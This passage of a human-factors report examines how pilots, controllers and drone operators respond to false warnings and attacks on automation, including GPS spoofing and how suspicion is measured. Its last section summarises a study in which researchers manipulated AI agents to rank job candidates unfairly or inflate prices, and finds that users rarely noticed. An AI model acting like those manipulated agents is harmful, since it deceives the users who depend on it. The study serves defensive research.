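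An attack has both an external and an internal cause. The attacker is outside the vehicle, so people may blame the attacker and keep trusting the automation in ordinary conditions. But the attack also reveals a weakness in the vehicle, and people may blame the manufacturer for leaving it there. Luo's study does not show which reaction would be stronger.

People may blame the automation whether a fault or an attack caused the problem. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness in human-agent teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people tend to blame automation for bad results and are reluctant to credit it for good ones. In the paper's own experiment, 54 people moved boxes in a computer game with a robot partner. For half of them, the robot began to fail in the second game. The failures made these people trust and like the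 robot less, and made them less dependable partners to it.

A failure by a person has somewhat different consequences from a failure by automation. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners who did an equivalent job in a simulated plant. In the first of its two experiments, trust influenced how people shared out the work in both cases, but the relationship was weaker with human partners. The human partner was a colleague, so we can infer little from this result about how people respond to a hostile stranger.

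Phil Morgan, a psychologist at Cardiff University, makes a much stronger claim about attacks. In research in the UK and Japan, most people tested would never get into a self-driving car again if such cars were hacked today, according to *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles*, a University of New South Wales announcement for one of his talks. The announcement adds that early evidence from Australia points the same way. Participants watched videos or took part in driving simulations, and the study the announcement cites was still under review.

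The announcement gives no figures and no comparison with an ordinary malfunction, so the effect Morgan describes could come from learning that the cars are dangerous, whatever the cause. People's claims about what they would never do are also a weak guide to what they will do after months of uneventful journeys. His participants' answers need not conflict with the behaviour of Payre's drivers, most of whom stayed in automated mode after a ransom demand. Those drivers were already on a motorway in a car that was still driving well, and they were in a simulator, where a crash could not hurt them.

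Operators would have good reason to regain trust more slowly after an attack than after a fault, even if both reduced trust equally at first. Suppose a faulty receiver gives a false position on half of all flights, and a technician repairs it. Ten good flights in a row would be strong evidence that the repair worked, because they would happen only about once in 1,000 attempts if it had failed. Ten good flights are much weaker evidence that an attacker has gone, because an attacker can choose when to act. Better evidence would be that someone had found and fixed the weakness the attacker used, but an operator at a screen usually has to learn that from somebody else.

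## Why operators switch off warning systems that are under attack

Operators lose trust in warning systems too, and a warning system is often easier to switch off than the automation it monitors. Responding to each false warning takes effort away from other tasks. An operator who finds nothing behind a warning also has less reason to believe the next one. If false warnings continue, the operator may decide that the warnings aren't worth the effort, and lower the system's sensitivity or switch it off.

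People who have heard many false alarms stop believing the warnings, so they respond slowly to a real one or not at all. This is called the cry-wolf effect. But an operator can keep obeying a warning for some time after they stop believing it.

In a hypothetical example, a pilot makes 400 flights a year and gets a genuine collision warning on one of them. Before take-off, the pilot thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system is malfunctioning and will give repeated warnings. By Bayes' rule, the first warning multiplies the odds of a malfunction by 400, from about 0.001 to 0.4, which is a probability of about 29 per cent. A second, unrelated warning on the same flight raises the odds to 160, a probability of more than 99 per cent. Even then, a 1 in 160 chance of a collision may justify a steep climb. The pilot may therefore keep climbing and descending in response to warnings that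 are almost certainly false, and turning down the system is one way to stop.

### False alarms and misses

Researchers have usually claimed that false alarms mainly reduce compliance (acting on an alarm) and that misses mainly reduce reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm). This would be sensible, because a system that raises many false alarms can still miss very few real problems.

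Two experiments in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* support the claim. People flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures. They handled failures worse when the warning aid gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures, presumably because they were checking the gauges themselves. The paper concludes that the two effects are relatively independent.

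Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found otherwise with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no warning aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but added 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Students in the last two groups knew which kind of mistake to expect.

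After a true alarm, students with an aid prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect aid. Even students with no aid responded to failures faster, in 0.91 seconds. Misses did not reduce compliance, since students with an aid prone to misses responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds.

False alarms also made students worse at tracking before any alarm had sounded, even though this group could depend completely on the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms make people rely less on the aid's silence as well as comply less with its alarms. One explanation they offer is that people notice false alarms more than misses and so come to think of the aid as generally error-prone.

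Another possible explanation is that students in the false-alarm group looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm they knew was coming. They heard one in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that the students then took more time to decide, not less. Either way, frequent false alarms took attention from the other task even between alarms.

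Eye-tracking data are consistent with this. According to Dixon and colleagues, people with a false-alarm-prone aid looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks during the simulated drone flights in Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. That study had too little data for a firm conclusion. The evidence that misses don't affect compliance with alarms is stronger than the evidence that false alarms don't affect reliance on silence.

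Frequent false alarms do not always produce a cry-wolf effect in experts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records for 497 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these, 47 per cent were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and did not ignore more of them. Controllers often acted before the alert came, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves, whereas a pilot flying in cloud cannot see a hill ahead.

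False alarms can outnumber real alerts in air traffic control. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African control system to be false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimate in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62 per cent of conflict alerts were unnecessary in US centres that handle aircraft en route. They based this estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it may count some real alerts that controllers ignored.

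### Thirty pilots and three attacks

In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) tested how airline pilots respond when an attack affects a safety system. The 30 pilots were qualified to fly the Airbus A320 or had recently moved to larger Airbus aircraft. In a simulator, each flew a practice flight of about half an hour, then three flights with a different attack on each. The researchers interviewed the pilots after every attack.

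| | False collision alerts | False terrain alarm | False landing guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the pilots saw** | Repeated warnings about aircraft that were not there | A "pull up" alarm about 500 feet above the ground on approach | Normal-looking guidance that kept them about 350 feet too high |
| **What they did at first** | All but one obeyed the instructions while full alerting was on | 20 aborted the approach and 10 landed | 26 aborted the approach and 4 landed |
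| **What they did in the end** | 11 switched the system off, 15 reduced its alerting and 4 left it alone | 12 switched the system off and 18 landed with it on | 18 of the 26 stopped using the landing system and 8 kept only its left–right guidance |
| **Felt at least some distrust** | 29 | 29 | 23 |
| **Thought the aircraft was less safe** | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The collision avoidance system first announces a nearby aircraft. If that aircraft comes closer, the system tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold the current vertical speed, and the pilot must obey within seconds. Pilots can turn off these instructions and keep the traffic announcements, or turn off both by putting the system on standby.

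Twenty-six pilots reduced the alerting, and 11 of them ended with the system off. Pilots first reduced it after an average of about 4.5 compulsory manoeuvres. Those who later switched the system off did so after about three more traffic announcements, although two went straight from full alerting to standby. Three of the four who kept full alerting also thought the warnings were false, but considered it too risky to reduce the alerting. The fourth did not know that the simulator had a reduced setting.

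Most pilots recognised the alerts as false. Some said they normally get at most one such instruction a year, and others noticed that the air traffic controller could not see the intruding aircraft. But they had no checklist for false collision alerts, and every new instruction interrupted their other work. Many said that turning the system down meant giving up some protection to avoid being too busy to fly properly. Six made extra manoeuvres to avoid the non-existent aircraft, and two returned to the airport they had left.

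Pilots had more freedom with the terrain alarm, because a crew that is certain of its position may disregard it below 1,000 feet. Ten pilots landed on the first approach, seven of them because they had identified the alarm as false. The 20 who aborted generally described their response as automatic. On the second approach, 11 of those 20 switched the system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one aborted again before switching it off.

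87 per cent of pilots turned down or switched off the system they had to obey, and 40 per cent switched off the one they were allowed to ignore. This fits the idea that pilots turn down warnings largely to avoid the work of responding. However, the collision alerts came more often and lasted longer, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the rules.

The false landing guidance did not set off an alarm. Pilots who aborted did so at an average of 930 feet, just over a minute before touchdown, often because the lights beside the runway showed they were too high. This attack added the least workload on average. Pilots had other ways to land, and some had encountered faulty landing guidance in ordinary flying. After the first approach, nine pilots used satellite navigation, two asked a controller to guide them by radar, one used a radio beacon and six landed by sight.

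### What the 38 per cent figure counts

*Safety vs. Security* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, states that pilots switched off the attacked safety system in 38 per cent of cases. The 2020 version replaces this with "over a third". Neither version shows the calculation, but two sums give the same answer:

Warning systems only: (11 + 12) ÷ 60 = 38%

All three systems: (11 + 12 + 11) ÷ 90 = 38%

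The extra 11 in the second sum are the pilots who changed to satellite navigation or radar guidance. Smith and colleagues probably included them, because they say in their abstract that at least a third of pilots switched off the system in each of the three attacks. If so, some of the 38 per cent had only chosen another way to land, which is a normal response to bad guidance. The sum still leaves out the seven who landed by sight or with a radio beacon, although they had stopped using the landing system too.

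The paper is also unclear about how many pilots switched off the terrain system. The table of actions and one passage give 12, but another passage implies 18 by describing the 18 pilots who did not answer a question about later trust as the ones who had switched the system off. However, 18 is the number who landed with it on, 10 on the first approach and eight on the second. The paper seems to have swapped the two groups, and 12 is almost certainly right. Using 18 would raise the two percentages to 48 and 44.

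### Limits of the pilot experiment

The pilots knew that the study was about cyber attacks, but not which systems would be affected or when. Smith and colleagues argue that this knowledge made the pilots more alert, and that the results therefore show them at their best. Expecting an attack may also have made them quicker to dismiss an alarm and switch off the system. On an ordinary flight, a pilot who has never considered an attack might obey the alarms for longer.

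Every pilot faced the attacks in the same order, and the experimenter explained each attack after the flight. By the last one, the pilots had experienced two attacks and heard how they worked. Practice, suspicion or tiredness could therefore partly explain the differences between the three systems.

Each pilot also flew alone, using general-purpose controls and two gaming computers. The experimenter pressed buttons on request and acted as the air traffic controller but gave no advice. Eight pilots felt heavily limited by the set-up and 18 felt somewhat limited. In an airliner, one pilot could deal with the alerts while the other flew, so the workload that led people to switch systems off may have been unusually high in the experiment. A second pilot might also object to switching off a safety system.

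Nearly all the pilots said they would do the same in a real aircraft: all 30 for the collision alerts, 27 for the terrain alarm and 28 for the landing guidance. They told this to the experimenter face to face, after a simulated flight in which mistakes could not hurt anyone. The simulation also contained no real collision threat, so no pilot could miss a genuine warning by having the collision alerts off.

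Like Gontar and colleagues' experiment, this one did not include an ordinary fault with the same symptoms as the attacks. Smith and colleagues compare the two only by argument, contrasting faults that have a checklist with attacks that the procedures do not cover. Most pilots treated the attacks as faults. Their training helped them keep the aircraft safe but did not necessarily help them find the cause. Smith and colleagues conclude that crews should ultimately handle a fault and an attack in much the same way.

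Pilots would also have no checklist for a broken collision avoidance system that kept giving false instructions, and they would probably turn it down as readily as one under attack.

### Satellite-navigation interference

Airline crews now get false terrain warnings on real flights. Interference with satellite navigation can block the signal (jamming) or give the receiver a false position (spoofing). Newer terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a map of the ground ahead, so a false position can set off a "pull up" call at a safe height. A false position can also prevent a call when the danger is real, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association.

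The best long-term figures come from equipment on board rather than pilots' reports. IATA recorded 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, twice that (56.1) in 2024, and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures do not measure spoofing separately, and IATA was still developing a measure of it in February 2026. A receiver that accepts a false position may not register a loss, so the figures are a poor guide to how many crews hear false terrain warnings.

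Other records concern spoofing directly. The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025) cites Dutch incident statistics with 983 cases of false positions in the first ten months of 2024. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that outside analysts had counted more than 1,100 affected flights a day that August, up from a few dozen in February. The *GPS Spoofing Final Report* (2024) by OpsGroup, an association of people who work in flight operations, put the number at about 1,500 a day, up from 300 earlier in the year. OpsGroup called this a 500 per cent increase, but it is 400 per cent.

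OpsGroup also surveyed flight crews and received almost 2,000 replies. About 70 per cent rated their concern about the effect of spoofing on safety as very high or extreme, and 91 per cent rated it at least moderate, according to AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024). These percentages measure concern, not how often incidents occurred, and crews who had experienced spoofing were probably more likely to reply.

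OpsGroup's working group considered the weakened terrain warning the greatest safety concern. Its summary, published on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes an "astounding" number of false alerts. The warning system may not work properly even after the GPS signal returns, and a receiver can look normal while it still holds false data. IATA found in a sample of about 370,000 flights that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

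OpsGroup reports in *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* that false terrain alerts have become routine, sometimes occurring hours after the spoofing, and that many crews are losing trust in the terrain warning system and switching it off. The false alerts also cause aborted landings, which add to the crew's workload. Neither OpsGroup nor IATA says how many crews switch the system off, so there is no real-world figure to compare with the 40 per cent from the simulator. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* reports that false warnings have continued near conflict zones, including the region affected by the Iran war.

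*GPS Interference*, a slide deck from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how pilots trained to trust their instruments and follow procedures must either ignore repeated alerts or carry out mandatory escape manoeuvres. They cannot mute the spoken warnings or turn them down. The slides list workload and desensitisation as consequences. Aviation-safety officials told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that spoofing had not yet posed major safety risks, but that managing false alerts could divide pilots' attention if something more serious went wrong.

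### When switching off is reasonable

Leaving a warning on is worthwhile when:

Chance of unnoticed danger × chance the warning catches it × chance the crew obey × loss avoided > cost of the false alarms

Suppose, as another invented example, that losing an aircraft does 1,000,000 units of harm and that the crew expect 10 false terrain alarms. Each false alarm does 5 units of harm if they carry out the escape manoeuvre and 1 if they only put up with the noise. The system would detect a real danger 90 per cent of the time.

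| Situation | Chance of unnoticed danger | Average saving | Cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cruise, crew obey every alarm | 1 in 100 million | 0.009 | 50 |
| Approach in cloud near mountains, crew obey every alarm | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 50 |
| The same approach, crew ignore every alarm | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 10 |

Switching the warning system off makes sense at high cruise, where the aircraft is far above the ground. On the approach, the crew should leave the system on and obey it. Leaving it on and ignoring it is the worst choice in this example, because the alarms distract the crew without protecting them. In practice, a crew that doubts an alarm may still check the height above the ground, which preserves some of the benefit.

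Spoofing changes two of these numbers. If it lowers the chance that the system catches a real danger from 90 to 40 per cent, the average saving on the approach falls to 40, and switching off becomes the better choice. But the false position may also lead the aircraft towards high ground. If that raises the chance of unnoticed danger to 1 in 4,000, the saving is 100 and the crew should leave the system on. The crew are unlikely to know either probability during the approach.

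Crews can sometimes switch off only part of the terrain warning system. OpsGroup's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) advises them to inhibit its look-ahead function, which depends on GPS, at cruising altitude if they have an approved procedure for doing so. Other warnings use the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, without GPS. A crew that inhibits only the look-ahead function, rather than the whole system, should keep those warnings. Deciding when to turn the look-ahead function back on is harder, because false alerts can continue for hours and the aircraft will need the protection when it descends.

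Pilots can make a similar compromise with the collision-avoidance system by turning off its instructions, which still lets them hear about nearby traffic and see it on the display. If they put the system on standby, they lose that information too, and it can no longer coordinate with another aircraft to decide which one should climb. In Smith and colleagues' simulator, turning off only the instructions was therefore easier to justify than switching to standby, although the pilots who chose standby had good evidence that the intruders were false.

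Air traffic controllers can replace some of the lost terrain protection. IATA recommends a ground-based warning that compares the altitude an aircraft transmits with the minimum safe altitude for the area. The warning uses altitude measured by air pressure, so it does not depend on GPS. But controllers also get false alarms. Friedman-Berg and colleagues estimated that 91 per cent of these altitude warnings in US en-route centres were unnecessary.

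## How well operators tell attacks from false alarms

In two experiments with unmanned vehicles, researchers asked people to tell real warnings from false ones, a harder task that the pilots in Smith and colleagues' collision-warning simulator never faced. In one of the experiments, the researchers also measured how suspicious the operators became.

### The three parts of suspicion

Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, reviewed research from fields including psychology, marketing and neuroscience. They defined suspicion as a state of simultaneous uncertainty, perceived possible malicious intent, and extra mental activity, such as thinking of other explanations for a mismatch. The operator of drone four is suspicious if they don't know whether the map is wrong, think somebody may have tampered with it, and are trying to work out what else could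 explain the warehouses.

An operator is suspicious only when all three parts are present. One who looks for a broken receiver without considering an attacker is troubleshooting. One who has decided that the position is false distrusts the report rather than suspecting it, because the uncertainty is gone. Bobko and colleagues conclude that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it. If so, an operator who has seen a year of good GPS positions will be slow to suspect an attack, and one who already distrusts an unreliable drone may suspect one too easily.

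Suspicion also differs from paranoia. Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2017), in *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation*, a report for the US Air Force, describe paranoid people as having already decided, irrationally, that somebody means harm. The report includes a questionnaire on how prone people are to suspicion, with 11 everyday situations. In one, a computer is running slower than normal, and people rate how well each of four reactions describes them:

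| Reaction to the slow computer | What agreement indicates |
|---|---|
| Carry on, since it is probably nothing | Trust |
| Try to think of reasons for it | Uncertainty and a search for explanations |
| Worry that a hacker is trying to do harm | Uncertainty and perceived malicious intent |
| Feel certain that something is very wrong and shut the computer down | Paranoia |

None of the reactions combines all three parts of suspicion. The last one also mixes a belief with an action, and somebody who is uncertain can sensibly shut down a computer as a precaution.

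### Measuring suspicion

Bobko and a colleague wrote a 20-statement questionnaire to measure how suspicious somebody is at a particular time. People say how much they agree with each statement, such as one about being on guard. Some statements cover one part of suspicion and others cover suspicion in general. They first tried the questionnaire on 52 bank employees.

The questionnaire doesn't separate the parts of suspicion well. When 261 students completed a version of it, their scores on the different groups of statements tended to rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.78. A statistical model that treated the groups as distinct fitted the answers better than the alternatives, but only marginally well. Averaging all 20 answers can also give a middling score to someone who is very uncertain but suspects nobody, even though that person is not suspicious at all by Bobko's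 definition.

Hirshfield, Bobko and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Human Operators' Suspicion in the Detection of Cyber Attacks*, measured suspicion to classify attacks. They grouped the cues that computer users see during different attacks, related each group to how much suspicion it raises, and linked suspicion to users' mental and emotional states. They hypothesized that suspicion moves a person from normal work to a response, such as calling the IT department, which would mean that even a very damaging attack gets no response unless it raises suspicion.

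Hirshfield and colleagues also suggest that physiological sensors could monitor operators' mental states. One candidate sensor shines near-infrared light into the head and measures how much comes back, which reveals changes in the blood that accompany brain activity. Calhoun and colleagues list a trial, too small to establish much, in which ten people watched video chats from a partner while text on the screen told them to be suspicious or trusting. A sensor for suspicion would have to distinguish it from ordinary workload, since both involve mental effort.

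Two other studies in the Air Force programme suggest that suspicion depends on more than the evidence. In one, 31 people watched videos of students who might have cheated, and became more suspicious after discussing them in a group. The increase was greater when the researchers had planted someone in the group to voice suspicion. Preliminary results from the other study, which had about 370 participants, show suspicion rising, levelling off and then falling. A control-room crew could therefore come to suspect an attack simply by discussing it, and a lone operator's suspicion could fade before anyone has resolved it.

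### Suspicion in busy people

An experiment with 261 students tested whether busy people are less suspicious. In each trial, the students chose one of three routes for a military convoy, with a recommendation from an automated adviser. Their training included a warning that enemy agents might have hacked the adviser. Some students had unlimited time. Others had to calculate the fuel for each route by hand, choose within 15 seconds, or do both.

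Suspicion generally fell as the load rose, but load accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in overall scores. The busier students reported that they searched less for explanations and felt less general suspicion, but their uncertainty did not differ significantly. The researchers also say that load reduced perceived malicious intent, although their overall test for this was not significant. They suggest that the load may have been too light, since students could have put little effort into the fuel calculation.

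The quality of the advice made more difference. The adviser always recommended the best route to some students and the worst route to others, and gave a third group a mixture. The students who always got the worst advice were the most suspicious. The researchers had expected the mixture to raise the most suspicion, because it leaves people most uncertain about the next recommendation.

Their reaction was reasonable. An adviser that picked routes at random would choose the worst of three in all six scored trials only about once in 729 attempts, so the bad advice suggests a cause other than chance. An enemy could produce that record, but so could software that ranked the routes backwards.

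If a higher workload makes operators even slightly less suspicious, those with the most to watch are the least likely to think of an attack without being prompted. The convoy experiment can't show whether they would miss more attacks, because it measured how suspicious people felt and not whether they detected anything.

### Air Force officers and an attack detector

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) tested 32 US Air Force officers as operators of an unmanned ground vehicle. Over eight scenarios, an automated attack detector called the Sentinel alerted them to some attacks, missed others and sometimes gave false alarms. The researchers measured the officers' suspicion and judged each response by how desirable the decision was and how long it took.

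The officers became suspicious when an alert was combined with an attack, but not when there was only an alert. They evidently needed more evidence than the Sentinel's alert before they suspected anyone. When the Sentinel gave a false alarm, 95.3 per cent of their responses were highly desirable.

The officers had more trouble with attacks that the Sentinel missed. Even without an alert, they became more suspicious and looked for more information, so some of them must have noticed that the vehicle was not behaving as it should. But they took longer to respond and disagreed more about what to do. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2 per cent of the responses as less desirable and counted 21.9 per cent as over-reliance on the Sentinel, which had given no alert.

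These percentages match whole numbers out of 64, the number of responses 32 officers would give in two scenarios each. On that basis, 61 of the 64 responses to false alarms were highly desirable. Of the 64 responses to missed attacks, 11 were less desirable and 14 showed over-reliance. If no response falls into both categories, the other 39 (61 per cent) were better. With so few responses, the true rate of over-reliance among similar officers could plausibly be from about 14 to 33 per cent, and the range should be somewhat wider because each officer responded twice.

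*Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* (2017), an earlier paper from the same research, also reports that alerts alone did not create suspicion. It adds that an alert can prompt a wider search for information, which may then lead to suspicion. This is compatible with the extra workload that Gontar and colleagues found after a false warning, because an alert can give a person more to check without leaving them suspicious afterwards.

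Officers who were more suspicious performed worse, which seems to conflict with Hirshfield and colleagues' expectation that suspicion helps people respond to attacks. But suspicion may not have caused the poor performance, because a missed attack is a hard scenario that could both raise suspicion and lead to poor decisions. A fairer test would compare more and less suspicious officers in the same scenario, or make some officers suspicious before the scenario began.

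### Suspicion and response time

Gay and colleagues measured performance partly by response time, so their finding that suspicious officers performed worse implies that they were slower. The slow responses to missed attacks are consistent with this. Gay's doctoral dissertation from the same line of research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, appears to contradict it. The abstract reports a significant negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which, taken literally, means that more suspicious people responded faster.

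The way the dissertation scored response time may explain the conflict. If a high score meant a quick response, the negative correlation would mean that suspicious people were slower, as in the 2019 paper. The dissertation's abstract also reports a direct relationship between response time and performance. This scoring would make that result easier to understand, because otherwise people who took longer would have performed better.

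Both statements could also be true. A missed attack might make nearly everybody slower and more suspicious, while within each scenario the most suspicious officers still decided sooner than the others. Neither abstract includes enough detail about the analysis to settle the question. The slower response to missed attacks is the safer finding to rely on, because Gay and colleagues state it directly and it does not depend on the sign of a correlation.

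### Checking drones after a warning

The six-drone simulator described at the start of this report was also used to measure how well people tell real attacks from false alarms. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34, with no formal training in recognising attacks, each completed two 18-minute sessions. They supervised three drones and received six attack warnings in one session, and supervised six drones and received nine warnings in the other. Seven of the 15 warnings (47 per cent) were false.

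During a real attack, the drone turned at least 30 degrees off its planned course while the map kept showing a false position. A warning naming the drone appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. The operator compared the camera view with the map, then either sent the drone home or dismissed the warning.

| | Operator decided it was an attack | Operator decided it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** | 78% | 22% |
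| **False warning** | 16% | 84% |

Operators got every decision right in 23 of the 72 sessions. Twelve of the 36 operators, or a third, lost at least one drone. The published figure of 17 per cent is correct only as a share of sessions.

People who played more video games made more correct decisions (p = 0.039), and the two who played daily made no mistakes. This is weak evidence for recruiting gamers, although it is consistent with Stutts's finding that gamers controlled drones about as well as aviators.

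The researchers assumed that the camera always showed the true scene, so operators had a reliable way to check each warning.

Operators' decisions were correct more often with some landmarks than with others. Operators used distinctive road patterns in 59 per cent of their checks, and 86 per cent of the decisions based on them were correct. The figure was 81 per cent for distinctive buildings and 80 per cent for places where land meets sea, such as the shoreline that drone four should have been crossing. The researchers did not report a significance test for these differences, and operators may have used the shoreline when nothing better was nearby.

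Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, later modelled the sequence of actions people took while checking for attacks. They used a hidden Markov model, which infers a series of unseen stages from recorded actions. They found two main strategies, but people using one did not detect attacks significantly better than people using the other.

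### Task load and slow decisions

Supervising six drones instead of three did not measurably change how well people judged the warnings, but average damage from hazard areas rose from 9.6 to 31.4. Part of the increase is because a fleet of six has twice as many drones to damage. If the figures are totals for the fleet, damage per drone still rose by about 63 per cent, from 3.2 to 5.2.

Operators may have neglected the routes to keep their decisions about attacks accurate. They knew from a warning which drone to look at, but a hazard area could appear anywhere without notice. Alternatively, detection may have worsened and the experiment was too small to show it. Each person faced only three real attacks in the easier session and five in the harder one, so a single mistake changes a score a lot.

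People who took longer to decide about warnings were less accurate (correlation −0.375). The researchers take this as a sign that early decisions are better. But difficult cases probably take longer and produce more mistakes, and if so, telling operators to hurry would only cause more mistakes. People who are bad at matching a picture to a map are also likely to be both slower and less accurate.

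The published p-value of 0.001 for the correlation between slowness and error was calculated as if the 72 sessions came from 72 people. Recalculating it for 36 people gives about 0.02, so the correlation probably holds. A weaker correlation, between time spent counting road junctions and poor detection, is less certain because the same correction would raise its p-value from 0.019 to about 0.10.

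The largest limitation is that every attack came with a warning. The 78 per cent is the rate at which people confirmed attacks somebody had already pointed out to them. In practice, a detection aid would miss some, and the chance that an operator recognises an attack would be:

Chance the aid warns × chance the operator believes it + chance the aid misses × chance the operator notices unaided

Suppose the aid catches 90 per cent of attacks. Operators who believe 78 per cent of its correct warnings would then recognise 70 per cent of all attacks from those warnings. If they also noticed half of the 10 per cent that the aid missed, which is purely a guess, the total would be 75 per cent. Gay and colleagues' experiment suggests that people do notice some unannounced attacks, but its over-reliance rate comes from different people and a different vehicle, so it can't replace that guess.

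### Separating skill from caution

An operator who called every warning an attack would recognise 100 per cent of attacks and have no skill at all. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell two things apart, from the person's inclination to give one answer. The usual measure of sensitivity is d-prime:

d′ = z(share of real attacks called attacks) − z(share of false warnings called attacks)

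The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the drone operators:

d′ = z(0.78) − z(0.16) = 0.772 + 0.994 ≈ 1.8

Guessing would give a d′ of 0. Someone with a d′ of 1.8 who saw one real and one false warning side by side would pick the real one about 89 per cent of the time, so the operators were fairly good at this task. They were slightly inclined to dismiss warnings, since they called 49 per cent of them attacks when 53 per cent were real.

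This calculation combines the decisions of all 36 people and assumes that the evidence for real and false warnings follows two bell curves of equal width. It also describes operators who had a reliable camera and faced an attack that turned the drone sharply. An attacker who moved a drone slowly away from its route would give operators much less to see, which would lower d′.

### When real attacks are rare

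More than half of the warnings in the drone experiment were real, but in ordinary service the proportion could be tiny. By Bayes' rule, equally skilled operators would then be wrong much more often when they decided that a drone was under attack.

If only 10 of 1,000 warnings were real, operators performing at the rates from the experiment would recognise about 8 of the real attacks. They would also mistake 158 of the 990 false warnings for attacks, so fewer than 5 per cent of their 166 "attack" verdicts would be correct.

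| Share of warnings that are real | Verdict of "attack" is correct | Verdict of "false alarm" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (the experiment) | 85% | 77% |
| 10% | 35% | 97% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 99.7% |

The operators' verdicts would still be useful. Before the check, a warning has a 1 per cent chance of being real. That chance rises to 4.7 per cent after a verdict of "attack" and falls to about 0.25 per cent after a verdict of "false alarm". Sending the drone home at a 4.7 per cent chance of attack is worthwhile if losing it would be more than about 20 times as bad as abandoning a mission over a false alarm. That may well be true for an expensive drone on a routine survey.

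Operators who kept finding false alarms would probably start to demand stronger evidence. If this stricter standard led them to mistake only 1 per cent of false warnings for attacks, then with the same d′ they would recognise only about 29 per cent of real attacks, and their "attack" verdicts would be correct about 23 per cent of the time. A manager who counted needless returns would think them much more reliable, even though they missed most attacks.

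When attacks are rare and a needless return is about as bad as a lost drone, operators are right to be strict, requiring strong evidence before they treat a warning as an attack. If losing a drone is much worse, they should still send some sound drones home. An experiment with equal numbers of real and false warnings can estimate how well people tell them apart, but it is a poor guide to how strict they will be after months without an attack.

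Better evidence would help operators more than being stricter or more lenient about what they call an attack. If they could wait for a clear road junction before deciding, or check a second source that the attacker can't reach, they might recognise more attacks without also sending home more drones that are working properly.

### Noticing that an AI agent has been manipulated

People who supervise software agents face a similar problem, often without a check as independent as the drone's camera. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to complete tasks with AI agents that the researchers had manipulated. One agent, for example, ranked job candidates unfairly, and another inflated a travel price. Each person did three tasks and was later asked whether anything had seemed unusual. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

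| Protection | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| A pop-up that interrupted suspicious output | 25.0% |

Only 2.7 per cent of participants in Li and colleagues' study correctly identified the attack. The drone operators' 78 per cent is not a fair comparison, because they knew that attacks were part of their job and received a specific warning each time. Li and colleagues deliberately gave people an ordinary task without telling them it was a security test.

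Li and colleagues describe these rates as shares of participants, but the numbers fit shares of tasks better. For instance, they report that 6.8 per cent of 69 technical professionals noticed something, which is not a whole number of people. If each person is counted once per task, 14 out of 207 gives 6.8 per cent. The 8.6 per cent would likewise be 47 out of 549 tasks, so as many as 26 per cent of people could have noticed at least one attack.

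The effect of the warnings is also uncertain. The paper's text gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 for the three kinds of protection, but its results table gives 183, 60 and 60. Only the first set looks like the balanced random assignment the paper describes. People who saw the pop-up may also have answered "yes" because the pop-up itself was unusual.

Li and colleagues conclude that experts were more vulnerable in some tasks. With the disclaimer alone, the technical professionals noticed something in 6.8 per cent of cases and other users in 9.6 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

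The experiment had no group with a normal agent, so it can't show how often people would have reported something unusual when nothing was wrong. Without that false-alarm rate, researchers can't calculate d′, a measure of how well people tell a manipulated agent from a normal one. Judging by the results, most of the manipulation probably went unnoticed.

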